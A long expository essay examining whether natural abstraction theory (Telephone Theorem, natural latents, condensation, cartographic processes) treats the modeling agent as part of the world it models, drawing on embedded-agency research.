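# Whether natural abstraction theory includes the modeling agent in the world it models

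## Abstraction, embedded agents and four ways of being part of the modeled world

Natural abstraction theory is a research program about concepts. It studies which summaries of a complicated system many different minds, human or artificial, would arrive at on their own. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, developed most of it, working with David Lorell in recent years. In this section, a *modeler* is any system that forms such summaries, a *map* is its model, and the *territory* is the thing it models.

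Wentworth came to the subject partly from biology. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he describes how the bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar. A sensor molecule on the cell's surface gains phosphate groups when it contacts sugar and loses them at a steady rate. While the sugar concentration rises, the phosphate count stays high and the cell keeps swimming; when the concentration falls, the count drops and the cell tumbles, then swims off in a random direction. Biologists say such a cell keeps a model of its surroundings, but their equations contain only chemistry. Wentworth wanted a way to recover the model from the chemistry. A bacterium is part of the world it models, as is a person or a computer, but it is less obvious whether the theory that grew out of this interest still accounts for that.

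### Discarding information

Abstraction throws away information about a system while keeping some predictions about it reliable. A liter of air at room temperature contains roughly 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and it takes six numbers to fix the position and velocity of each one. Without any of those numbers, the pressure can still be predicted to good accuracy from the number of molecules N, the volume V and the temperature T, using p = NkT/V, where k is a physical constant. Similarly, a street map leaves out potholes, building fronts and water mains, but a reader can still use it to work out how far the station is from the museum. Someone who wants to dig up the road needs a different map that shows the water mains.

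So an abstraction is good relative to a set of questions, and that threatens to make the notion empty, since any scrap of paper is a perfect abstraction for whatever questions it happens to answer. The theory's way out is a restriction on the questions. In everyday practice, as Wentworth puts it, abstraction usually means summarizing the information from some chunk of the world that is relevant "far away". Write X for the detailed state of the chunk, Y for something distant and f(X) for a summary. The summary is good enough if

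P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)),

that is, if someone who has only the summary predicts Y as well as someone who has every detail. "Far away" means that many noisy variables lie between X and Y, and the noise wipes out most of the detail on the way.

Some evidence suggests that people compress in a related way. *Constructing causal stories* reports three experiments on how people remember events, predict what comes next and generalize to new situations. Participants' errors were more consistent with their having stored a simplified causal model than with an alternative based on features.

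The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away is much lower-dimensional than the system itself; that most human concepts are summaries of this sort; and that a wide range of cognitive architectures converge on approximately the same ones. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, in their critique *Natural Abstractions*, summarize it as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. The structure of the world is supposed to explain this convergence. Wentworth told AXRP that abstraction is "mostly about the structure of the world", and he treats it as a separate, non-trivial claim that a mind's internal organization comes to reflect that structure. If he is right, the modeler's makeup should have rather little effect on the concepts it ends up with.

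In support of the convergence claim, *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out the likely referents, and that engineers can graft and merge parts of neural networks with some success. It also cites work by Huh and colleagues, who proposed that increasingly capable networks tend toward one shared statistical picture of reality. Later results are more mixed. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected the usual similarity measures for model size and found much weaker evidence of global convergence, though networks still agreed about which items are close neighbors. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found most of the agreement in how they process their inputs. The agreement was strongest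 on hard problems where the models' reasoning failed, and shared architecture accounted for part of it. Some of the apparent convergence may therefore come from similar training text and architectures rather than from the structure of the world. These results do not refute the convergence hypothesis, but it remains an open empirical claim.

### Agents inside and outside their worlds

An *embedded agent* is a physical part of the environment it models and acts on. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, surveys the difficulties this causes and begins with two characters.

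Alexei plays a video game. He sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

Demski and Garrabrant list four features of embedded agents, which they illustrate with an agent called Emmy. She lacks well-defined input and output channels, because she has no function to feed actions into and her choice of action is itself a fact about the environment that contains her. She is smaller than that environment, so she can't store an accurate, detailed model of it. She can reason about and improve herself. Her parts are similar to those of the environment, so both she and the environment can change her, for better or worse. These features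 overlap heavily. For example, an environment much bigger than the agent may contain copies of her, which makes it unclear where her outputs are.

AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter devised, is the mathematical version of Alexei. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward from the environment. It assigns a probability to every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so it can't be one of the environments it considers. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a "Cartesian dualist" because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, if an AIXI agent's environment contains another AIXI agent, that environment is outside the class the first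 agent considers, so guarantees that assume the true environment is in the class no longer apply.

An obvious repair is to have the agent treat its own actions as data to be explained by the same rules as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter tried this and considered a world whose only law is that each percept copies the action just taken. They proved that for some sequence of actions, the probability their modified agent gives to the resulting percepts shrinks to zero, though a human would spot the rule almost at once. The sequence is a worst case, and they don't know whether the agent would ever produce it. A standard rescaling of the probabilities also lets the agent learn deterministic worlds, including this one. Still, adding the agent's actions to the modeled history doesn't settle how the agent should learn from that history.

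*Embedded Agency* sorts the open problems into four areas:

- decision theory, or how to compare actions when one's own action is just another fact about the world;
- embedded world-models, or how to model a world that is larger than oneself and contains oneself;
- robust delegation, or how to build or become a more capable successor that still pursues the original goals;
- subsystem alignment, or how to keep one's own parts from working against the whole.

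In a simple example of the decision problem, an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the $5, then taking the $10 has probability zero. The usual formula for the expected value of taking the $10 conditions on that action, so it divides by zero.

Embedded world-models are the area of embedded agency closest to abstraction. A complete model of the environment would include a complete model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent itself, and *Embedded Agency* notes that "An agent can't fit inside its own head." The agent therefore needs high-level models, with tables and chairs in them instead of atoms, and a way to move between levels that don't quite match. It also has to learn even though the true world is not among its hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant warn that its beliefs may then oscillate forever, its estimates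 of hidden variables may be bad, and its attempts to identify causal structure may fail. Even an agent that knows the exact laws of its world will be unsure of most of their consequences, because working them out takes more computing than it has. The agent must also appear in its own model, which leads to paradoxes of self-reference.

Wentworth became interested in these problems because of the need to throw information away, and he came to think that most of them reduce to problems of abstraction.

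### Causes and information

His formal work describes territories with *causal graphs* (causal DAGs), in which arrows run from cause to effect and never form a cycle. Air pressure, for instance, has one arrow to the reading on a barometer and another to the chance of a storm. Seeing the needle fall is a reason to expect a storm, but pushing it down with a finger is not. Pushing the needle is an *intervention*, written do(X = x), which sets a variable from outside the graph and cuts the arrows into it. In symbols, P(storm | reading = low) is greater than P(storm), while P(storm | do(reading = low)) equals P(storm). This definition assumes that something outside the graph sets the variable. The assumption is harmless for a finger and a barometer, but less safe for Emmy, who is part of the world she models.

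Two variables X and Y are *conditionally independent* given a third, Λ, if someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about Y from X, so that P(X, Y | Λ) = P(X | Λ) P(Y | Λ). Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a die of unknown bias. A run of sixes is a reason to expect more sixes, unless one already knows the bias.

The *entropy* of a variable X, H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x), measures uncertainty about X. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. Conditional entropy, H(Y | X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. It is zero exactly when X determines Y, and close to zero when X nearly determines Y, as when X is a small patch of a photograph of a bicycle and Y is the bicycle's color.

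*Mutual information*, I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal odds, and someone flips it twice. Each flip has one bit of entropy, and either flip determines the other, so their mutual information is one bit. For someone who knows which coin it is, the mutual information is zero. The bias of the die and the face on this coin are *latents*, variables that are not observed directly but that a model uses to explain observations. The theory's current theorems are about a special kind of latent, the natural latent.

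### Four senses of being in the world one models

"The modeler is part of the world" can mean at least four things, and a theory may handle one well without addressing another. A cartographer drawing a map of the city she lives in is an example of such a modeler.

Her body, her desk and her half-finished sheet of paper are all in the city, so a full description of the city by anyone would include the state of her brain and the ink on the sheet. This is *physical inclusion*, which means that the modeler's own state is among the variables described. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) contains a formal example. It treats an agent's actions and observations as one joint history, and groups two pasts together whenever they give the same probabilities for everything that follows. The result is an abstraction of the agent and environment together, with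 no outside input. But the grouping depends only on the probabilities of the joint process, so an outsider who knew them could compute it, and the agent itself may or may not have such a model.

Suppose she now marks her own office on the map and notes in the margin that she tends to underestimate slopes. This is *self-modeling*, which means that a modeler's model contains a representation of the modeler. The representation can be as simple as a dot, which raises no paradox. But a map that showed every detail of the office would have to show the map on the desk, the map on that map, and so on.

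*Feedback* occurs when the modeler's predictions or actions change the variables it summarizes. When the mapmaker publishes a map marking a quiet shortcut, drivers read it and the shortcut fills with cars. *Embedded Agency* describes a worse case, in which the road being mapped is still under construction. The builders look at each map of its route and then deliberately build a different one, so no map they see can be accurate.

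In the *inside standpoint*, the modeler must choose the variables and its own boundary without an outside description to consult. This sense is the hardest to picture because the choices come before there is a map. The mapmaker must decide whether to draw streets, neighborhoods or flows of people, and whether her notebook and the assistant who measures the hills are part of her or part of the city. Demski and Garrabrant point out that anyone who asks how different agents would fare in a given decision problem has already carved the universe into an agent and a world with an agent-shaped hole, "which is most of the work!" They also worry that each hypothesis describes a world as if seen from outside, a perspective the philosopher Thomas Nagel called the "view from nowhere".

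The cartographer is included in all four ways, but many modelers are not. A thermometer hanging in a room is physically part of the room but has no representation of itself. An engineer decided what it would measure and where the instrument ends and the air begins, so it doesn't have to work from the inside standpoint either. It does warm or cool the air next to it, but by a negligible amount. A published traffic forecast can empty the road it predicted would be jammed, even if the program behind it has variables for roads and cars but none for itself or its readers. The sugar-seeking bacterium changes the concentration it will measure next whenever it swims, and nothing in the mechanism Wentworth describes looks like a self-model. Conversely, an astronomer who corrects her timings of the stars for her own slow reactions is modeling herself, but this has no effect on the stars.

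The senses are not fully independent. If a forecast changes the traffic, a complete causal graph of the traffic includes the forecast, so feedback implies a kind of physical inclusion. The forecaster's own graph may still omit the forecast, and it will then be wrong about interventions that involve the forecast.

Natural abstraction theory may handle each of these four senses, merely permit it, or leave it out. It handles a sense if some definition or theorem is about a modeler included in that way and draws a conclusion from it. It merely permits a sense if the mathematics is the same whether or not the modeler is included in that way, so the case is allowed but has no consequences in the theory. It leaves a sense out if the theorems apply only after someone has assumed the issue away or settled it outside the theory.

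## Where the modeler stands in the main theorems

The modeler is almost never one of the variables in the theory's central results. Where it appears, it is only as the holder of the probabilities, so P represents its beliefs about X. The earliest of these results doesn't include a modeler even in this role.

### The Telephone Theorem

A *Markov chain*, M₁ → M₂ → M₃ → ..., is a sequence of variables in which each depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. In the game of telephone, for example, each player hears only the player before, so if the third player loses a word, the fourth can't recover it. In any Markov chain, the mutual information between M₁ and Mₙ never increases as n grows.

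Wentworth applies this to nested closed surfaces around a chunk of the physical world, where Mₙ is the state of everything on the nth surface, counting outward. Any influence of the chunk on distant things has to cross every surface on the way, so the states form a Markov chain. A surface that separates inside from outside in this way is called a *Markov blanket*. The Telephone Theorem describes what information about M₁ remains at a very large distance.

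Wentworth gave a proof sketch, and Chan, Lang and Jenner worked it into a formal theorem in *Natural Abstractions*. They summarize each layer by

fₙ(Mₙ) = P(M₁ | Mₙ),

which is the set of probabilities for M₁ that follow from seeing Mₙ. This summary keeps everything in Mₙ that bears on M₁. They prove that fₙ(Mₙ) converges in probability to a limit as n grows. Beyond some distance, in other words, another step outward hardly changes what anyone could infer about the start.

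The proof starts from the mutual information I(M₁; Mₙ), which never rises as n grows and can't drop below zero, so it approaches a limit. For large n, the layers Mₙ and Mₙ₊ₖ therefore carry almost the same amount of information about M₁. In a Markov chain, the difference between the two amounts equals I(M₁; Mₙ | Mₙ₊ₖ), the information Mₙ adds about M₁ once Mₙ₊ₖ is known. Since that is close to zero, P(M₁ | Mₙ, Mₙ₊ₖ) ≈ P(M₁ | Mₙ₊ₖ). The farther layer Mₙ₊ₖ adds nothing about M₁ once Mₙ is known, so P(M₁ | Mₙ, Mₙ₊ₖ) also equals P(M₁ | Mₙ) exactly. Hence P(M₁ | Mₙ) ≈ P(M₁ | Mₙ₊ₖ), which means the summaries barely change between the two layers.

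For example, suppose each layer consists of two bits, and each step outward copies the left bit exactly and flips the right bit with probability 0.1. After one step, the right bit carries about 0.53 bits of information about its starting value, and after ten steps it carries less than 0.01. In the limit, the only information about M₁ that survives is the value of the left bit, which is conserved at every step, like the energy of an isolated system.

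Although the summary is called "conserved", Chan, Lang and Jenner warn in the appendix to their critique, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, that fₙ(Mₙ) and fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) may differ with certainty at every finite step. Suppose a bit flips with probability 1/100 at the first step, 1/1,000 at the second, 1/10,000 at the third and so on. The best estimate of the starting bit becomes slightly less confident at each step, so successive summaries are never equal, but one could still guess the starting bit correctly almost 99 percent of the time at any distance. In the same appendix, they also correct a common reading, which Wentworth himself has sometimes encouraged, that the theorem makes the surviving summary small. The theorem applies equally to a chain that copies everything.

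*A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* argues that the theorem has content only in the infinite case, and that this content isn't the limit of anything sensible about finite cases. That is a serious limitation for a theory of everyday concepts. A gear's speed matters to the mechanic beside it but not to anyone in another galaxy, so the concept may have disappeared long before the limit.

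None of this involves a modeler. P(M₁ | Mₙ) doesn't require an observer at layer n, although it looks like such an observer's belief. Wentworth considers this a strength of the theory. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis project update* he writes that predictions about a system "remain just as true even if they're not represented at all". His example is energy conservation, which holds in regions no human will ever see and still limits what sort of agent-like system could exist there.

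The theorem holds whether or not an observer is standing at layer 50. An observer there would be part of M₅₀, because M₅₀ is the state of everything on that surface. Information would pass through her brain to layer 51 just as it passes through the air around her.

### Alice, Bob and natural latents

The theory of natural latents explicitly mentions modelers. Wentworth and Lorell start from a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous, which is that two models can make exactly the same testable predictions but have completely different internal structures. So even if two people predict equally well, their concepts may not correspond.

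Their two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, each learn a model of the same environment. Alice's model is a probability distribution Pᴬ over two observables, X₁ and X₂, and her latent Λᴬ. Bob's is a distribution Pᴮ over the same observables and his own latent Λᴮ. Wentworth and Lorell require two things of these models:

- *Agreement on Observables*: Pᴬ(X₁, X₂) = Pᴮ(X₁, X₂), so Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the observables.
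- *Mediation*: in each model the observables are conditionally independent given the latent, which therefore accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ have to do with each other.

Under what conditions can Alice be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob happens to use? The answer turns on a further property, *redundancy*, which requires that each observable alone nearly fixes the latent:

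H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i,

with ε = 0 in the exact case. A latent with both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. Temperature is the standard example. Any one chunk of a gas at equilibrium is enough to estimate the temperature of the whole, which makes temperature redundant, and given the temperature, the detailed states of well-separated chunks are close to independent, which makes it a mediator. Many distributions have no natural latent at all, even approximately.

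The basic theorem is that a mediator determines any redundant latent. Suppose that Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, that Λ′ is redundant over them, and that both conditions hold exactly. Redundancy means that Λ′ can be computed from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Because Λ is a mediator, X₁ and X₂ are independent once the value of Λ is fixed, so anything computed from X₁ is then independent of anything computed from X₂. Since Λ′ can be computed from either one, it is independent of itself for any fixed value of Λ, so it must be constant. Each value of Λ therefore determines the value of Λ′.

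The approximate version degrades gracefully. If the mediation condition fails by ε_med bits (a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another) and the redundancy condition by ε_red bits, then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Any mediator determines a natural latent, and a natural latent determines any redundant latent. Two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so they are the same concept up to relabeling.

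Wentworth and Lorell's main result, the translatability theorem, is that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. The "if" half holds because Alice's latent is redundant, Bob's is a mediator, and a mediator determines any redundant latent.

For the "only if" half, they look for the most awkward latent that Bob could have. Suppose Bob simply takes Λᴮ = X₁. This satisfies mediation, because once X₁ is fixed it has no variation left to share with X₂. Alice's guarantee covers every permitted Bob, including this one, so her latent must be a function of X₁. But Bob could equally well have taken Λᴮ = X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂. That is redundancy, and since her latent was a mediator from the start, it is natural. (Without that starting assumption the argument would let in useless latents. A constant is a function of anything Bob could have in mind, but it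 explains nothing.)

If X₁ is Monday's weather in every detail and X₂ is Tuesday's, the proof needs a Bob whose entire concept of the weather is a complete record of Monday. No meteorologist thinks like this, and no physical one could store the record. The proof can use this Bob because "any latent Bob might have" covers any probability distribution, including those no physical modeler could implement. If we allowed only Bobs with limited memories, the "if" half would still hold, because a guarantee for all Bobs includes them. The "only if" half might fail, because some latents that aren't natural could be translatable among all the modelers small enough to fit in their world, and this proof couldn't rule that out.

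### Carol's coins

Wentworth and Lorell's worked example has only one modeler, Carol. She has a coin whose bias Λ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. She flips it 1,000 times and computes the median of the flips, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. X₁ and X₂ are the two batches of flips, and Λ′ is the median of the first.

Given the bias, the batches are independent, so mediation holds exactly and ε_med = 0. The first batch determines its own median. The second batch usually has the same median, but it may not if the coin is close to fair. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who has only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median, averaged over all possible biases.

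They check this figure with a rough estimate. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is uncertain only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. This has a probability of about 0.06, and the uncertainty there is roughly one bit, which gives an average of about 0.06 bits. With ε_red ≈ 0.058, the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 0.12 bits. Only one of the two redundancy errors is above zero here, so a proof that tracks them separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits.

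The result holds in only one direction. The bias almost determines the median, but the median barely constrains the bias, since coins with biases of 0.6 and 0.9 both give mostly heads in nearly every batch. The median is therefore redundant but not a mediator, so it isn't a natural latent.

The variables in the calculation are the bias, the two batches and the median. Carol is not one of them, although she flips the coin, keeps count and does the arithmetic. Only the median represents her thinking, and it is defined as a mathematical function of the flips. A real Carol might miscount. If she wrote down the wrong median once in a hundred times, her errors alone would create about 0.08 bits of uncertainty, more than the coin does.

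She can also be replaced without affecting the result. In an earlier version of the example, Wentworth and Lorell had two people, Alice and Bob, each flip a batch, and the conditions held or nearly held in the same way.

### What the theorems require of a modeler

Alice and Bob are hardly more substantial than Carol. The theorems use the following facts about them and no others:

- They make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about anything else.
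- They divide the observables in the same way, into X₁ and X₂.
- Each has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂ in his or her own model.
- In an earlier form of the argument, *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* (2024), their models have no connection with each other except through the data.

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob have finished learning and now make the same predictions. The theorem doesn't cover how much data Alice needed, how long she took, or whether she could have learned the distribution at all. The assumption is also fragile. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* concedes that arguably small differences between two agents' predictive distributions can sometimes make the theorems fail badly. It answers that the agents could settle such differences by experiment, since their models predict different things. That would be sensible for two scientists, but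 the theorem gives Alice and Bob no actions, so they cannot run experiments.

The strength of the theorem's guarantee depends on how the same data are divided into observables. Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two blocks of 500, because a single roll is poor evidence of the die's bias and the error bound grows with the number of observables. Here the person applying the theorem chooses the division, and Alice and Bob take it as given.

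Mediation is a condition on each agent's own beliefs, so X₁ and X₂ need to be independent given Λ only in each agent's model. Two forecasters who share a mistaken picture of the weather can translate each other's concepts perfectly. Unlike the Telephone Theorem, which Wentworth uses to describe how information travels through the world, the translatability theorem describes how two sets of beliefs relate to each other. It involves the world only through the assumption that both agents have learned to predict it.

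The requirement that the models be linked only through the data reveals the most about modelers as physical things. In the 2024 post, two agents, Alice and Bob, receive the same spreadsheet, with a sample in each row and a feature in each column. Redundancy there has the weaker meaning that any one column can be left out without losing information about the latent, and the latent may contain some randomness of its own. The conclusion is also weaker, because Alice's latent is a function of Bob's plus noise that is independent of everything else.

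The conclusion can fail if the agents have a private link. Suppose the data are two independent fair coin flips, and Alice and Bob share a secret random bit. Bob's latent is the secret bit, and Alice's records whether the first flip matches it. Each latent alone is pure noise with respect to the data, so it trivially passes both conditions. But anyone who holds both latents can work out the first flip. The "noise" that turns Bob's latent into Alice's is therefore the first flip, which is part of the data.

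*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* offers ways around the assumption, such as requiring that one of the latents have low entropy given the data. The 2025 redundancy condition does this because each observable nearly determines Alice's latent, which leaves little room for information that isn't in the data. This restricts the latents but doesn't address the links between modelers. Real modelers have many such links. Neighbors talk, students share teachers, and developers train one language model on the output of another.

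### Permitting a modeler and addressing one

A defender of the theory can fairly reply that the theorems hold for any joint distribution. X₁ could be the firing of Carol's neurons and X₂ the contents of her notebook, and the proofs would still hold. It would be odd to fault the theorems for this generality, since they can apply to agents without mentioning them.

The answer is correct, so the theorems permit embedded modelers. But they don't address them, because none of the theorems' conclusions depends on whether a variable belongs to a modeler. Suppose X₁ is Carol's flips and X₂ is the notebook in which she records them. If we replaced the notebook with an unrelated process that happened to have the same joint distribution with X₁, the theorem would give the same bound. The bound doesn't depend on whether somebody made the record to learn about the coin or might act on its contents.

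In the shepherd comparison, arithmetic is enough for counting sheep because the count doesn't depend on who does it. The natural abstraction hypothesis, however, is a claim about modelers, namely that a wide range of minds will arrive at the same summaries. A theorem about distributions supports that claim only with further premises about which distributions and latents a physical mind will end up with.

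Wentworth and Lorell suggest some premises of this kind. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that has to predict some observables from others through a narrow channel should tend to represent it. It is also the largest redundant latent, so a system that must cope with the loss of individual inputs should tend to track it. Both remarks concern modelers with physical limits, but Wentworth and Lorell present them as intuitive expectations rather than theorems, and say that convergence wasn't the paper's main focus. A commenter on their earlier mathematical post hoped for theorems that would start "For some bounded agent design" and go on to assume observations of a well-understood source and enough computing power. The commenter also noted that it was an open question which properties of environments and agents produce many natural latents.

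The theory comes closest to a modeler with a physical state in *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, where Alice's concept is the bias of a die and an interpretability researcher finds a pattern of activations in a neural network. If the pattern mediates between two batches of rolls, and either batch is enough to estimate it, then the pattern and Alice's concept each approximately encode the other. The latent here is located inside a machine, and the result would be useful if it held up in a real network. But the derivation doesn't use the fact that the activations belong to a system that learned them from the rolls, so the result would also follow if the same variable were a dial on the wall.

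Physical modelers, unlike distributions, also have limited computing power. The theorem makes Alice's latent a function of Bob's but puts no limit on how hard that function is to compute. For example, an encrypted file usually determines the original text by itself if the text is long enough and the key short, but someone without the key still can't read it. Wentworth and Lorell accordingly claim translatability "in principle" and leave the agents the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents, which may be most of the problem for an embedded agent with limited computing power.

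### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025) is closely related to natural latents. It judges a set of concepts by how efficiently someone could use them to answer questions, so one might expect it to place the modeler differently.

The theory starts from some *given variables*. A model attaches latents to sets of them. A latent attached to X₁ and X₂ helps to reconstruct both, while a latent attached only to X₃ concerns X₃ alone. *Condensation and Relevance* compares these attachments to a card catalogue that lists which books to fetch for a given situation. The model's score on a question about some of the given variables is the sum of the entropies of all the latents attached to any of them, each conditional on the more widely shared latents above it. This sum can never be less than the joint entropy of those variables. If the two are equal for every possible set of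 given variables, the condensation is perfect.

Suppose the given variables are two flips of the earlier coin, which has either two heads or two tails. One model has a single latent for which coin it is, attached to both flips. Answering a question about either flip takes one bit, and so does answering a question about both. These amounts equal the entropies, so the model is perfect. Another model stores each flip separately. It does equally well on either flip alone but needs two bits for both, when one would do. A model therefore scores better if it stores shared information once and attaches it to every variable that shares it.

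*A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026) gives a richer example with 36 points on a plane, which fall into four clusters arranged in two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones scores perfectly on the full set. It does badly on most smaller sets, because a question about one late point brings in all the points before it. A model with latents for the group centers, the cluster centers and the clusters' common shape comes much closer to the minimum on most of these questions.

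The same post relates the two theories. In a perfect condensation, any single given variable determines every latent attached to it, which is redundancy again. If two models both condense the same given variables perfectly, each latent in one is a function of its counterpart in the other together with the more widely shared latents above that counterpart. The agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case, because attaching Λ to all the given variables and a copy of each Xᵢ to that Xᵢ gives a perfect condensation. Eisenstat's theorem therefore covers whole hierarchies of concepts, while the natural latent theorem covers one concept at a time. *Elementary Condensation* summarizes his claim as roughly that there is a right answer to what concepts the data contain, and that any two agents who carve the data up well enough will agree on it.

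Eisenstat's theory, unlike Wentworth and Lorell's, includes a use for the concepts. A reader has questions and fetches only the books that bear on them. But this reader is only a way of counting bits. The score includes what the reader has to fetch but not the effort of working out an answer from it, and no variable describes the reader or changes when the reader learns something. The two agents must also agree on the given variables beforehand. *Condensation and Relevance* suggests the readings of scientific instruments as an example, and the theory starts once both agents have those readings.

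Current work might remove the modeler still further. *Research Directions in Condensation: Varieties of Objectivity* lists almost perfect condensation and a version based on algorithmic information, which measures a string of data by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. This measure needs no probability distribution over the data, whereas Wentworth and Lorell's theorem represents Alice and Bob only by a probability distribution.

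## The modeler as one variable in the causal graph

Wentworth's earlier work on abstraction dealt more with modelers. He collected much of it in *Abstraction 2020*, a sequence of posts toward "a theory of abstraction suitable for embedded agency". In several of the posts, the modeler is a node in the causal graph alongside the things it models, so they start from the premise that the modeler is physically part of the world. But a graph may have thousands of nodes, most of which aren't models of anything, so the theory also needs a way to distinguish a model, such as a weather forecast, from the things it models.

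### When a physical system contains a model

Suppose a seismologist has a network of unreliable earthquake sensors. She knows no statistics, so she gives each sensor one score for going off and another for staying silent, picks the scores by intuition, and adds them up. Wentworth points out that she has adopted a statistical model without knowing it. In a *Naive Bayes* model, a single hidden fact θ (here, whether there is an earthquake) causes all the readings x₁, ..., xₙ, and the sensors err independently of one another. The log odds of an earthquake are then

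ln [P(θ | x) / P(not θ | x)] = ln [P(θ) / P(not θ)] + Σᵢ ln [P(xᵢ | θ) / P(xᵢ | not θ)],

which is a constant plus one term for each sensor. Her total has the same form. Her scores may be poor and the sensors may not err independently, but then she is using a bad Naive Bayes model, which is still a Naive Bayes model.

Wentworth turns this into a test for any system that takes in data x and computes some f(x). The system has a Naive Bayes model embedded in it if there are functions G, g₁, ..., gₙ and a constant c such that

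G(f(x)) = c + Σᵢ gᵢ(xᵢ) for every possible x.

Here G decodes the system's output into log odds, gᵢ is the weight of the evidence from the ith input, and c represents the prior. Some systems fail the test. Consider a device with two switches that lights up when exactly one of them is on. Its output is the same for (0, 0) as for (1, 1), and the same for (0, 1) as for (1, 0), so

g₁(0) + g₂(0) = g₁(1) + g₂(1) and g₁(0) + g₂(1) = g₁(1) + g₂(0).

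Both equations hold only if g₁ and g₂ are constant, which means neither switch counts as evidence of anything. A commenter noticed that constant functions solve the equation for every system, so the test needs an extra condition to exclude them. Wentworth agreed and said he wasn't yet sure which condition was right.

Another commenter objected that this has little to do with embedded agency, because the test makes sense for a system with clean inputs and outputs, like Alexei's video game. Wentworth replied that it also makes sense without them, since one can check any chunk of a large computation for such a model. He thought this could help find the agent-like parts of a world before anyone has drawn a boundary around them.

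He also thought that, at least sometimes, it is an objective fact that a system models the world in a particular way. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, develop a more general test and reach a more cautious conclusion. They consider machines whose state changes in response to inputs. An interpretation assigns each state a probability distribution over some hidden variable, and is consistent if every change of state matches the update that Bayes' theorem prescribes. One of their machines stores only k, the number of heads minus tails it has received, and they interpret it as inferring which of two biases a coin has.

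However, the machine's workings don't determine which biases the coin could have. Suppose two biases are equally likely at the start. If the coin lands heads either 2/3 or 1/3 of the time, a count of k means odds of 2ᵏ to 1 in favor of 2/3. If the candidates are 3/4 and 1/4, it means odds of 3ᵏ to 1 in favor of 3/4. Both interpretations are consistent, so a count of 3 can stand for odds of 8 to 1 or 27 to 1. The seismologist's total has the same ambiguity, because doubling every weight gives another solution to Wentworth's equation. Virgo and colleagues conclude that a system's dynamics alone can't determine the correct interpretation, although its designer's intentions or its evolutionary history might. Wentworth's test can therefore show that some model fits a system, but not which model the system has.

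Philosophers of computation face a version of this problem. If a physical system implements a program whenever some mapping pairs its successive states with the program's, then far too many systems count as implementing it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adds a requirement about interventions: a change to the physical system must have the same result, after translation, as the corresponding change to the program. In the paper's example, part of a small neural network checks whether two inputs are equal. One hidden unit is active when the first input is larger and another when the second is larger, so the two units have equal activity exactly when the inputs match. Together they play the role of a single variable in a logic circuit, and overwriting both has the same effect as changing that variable. The requirement rules out many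 spurious mappings, but it concerns only the inside of the system. The coin counter would still meet it if its inputs were random static and there had never been a coin.

### Maps and the processes that make them

In *Cartographic Processes*, Wentworth describes the link between a model and its subject as a *cartographic process*, a causal process that produces a map (the model) from a territory (the subject). The map matches the territory if the answers to some class of questions about the map reliably predict the answers to the corresponding questions about the territory. For a street map of New York, the process includes the streets, the paper, and all the people, equipment and computations in between. The questions are about things like distances and which streets connect. The process doesn't have to involve people. In a digital thermometer, the air in the room is the territory and the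 readout is the map.

The map and the territory are both parts of one larger causal graph. Wentworth allowed the territory to be that entire graph, including the map, because he ultimately wanted maps of the processes that make maps. He also suspected that some account of probability would fit this setting without requiring endlessly repeated trials or a reasoner outside the world, but he said he didn't know what it was.

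An *embedded map* is a variable in a causal graph that estimates or summarizes other variables in the same graph. The simplest one, according to *Examples of Causal Abstraction*, is a sufficient statistic with its own node. A sufficient statistic is a summary of data that keeps everything the data contain about an unknown quantity. If Carol flips a coin a thousand times, for example, the number of heads is all she needs to estimate the coin's bias. If her tally has its own node, setting the tally to 700 has no effect on the coin or the flips, but it changes whatever Carol does next based on it.

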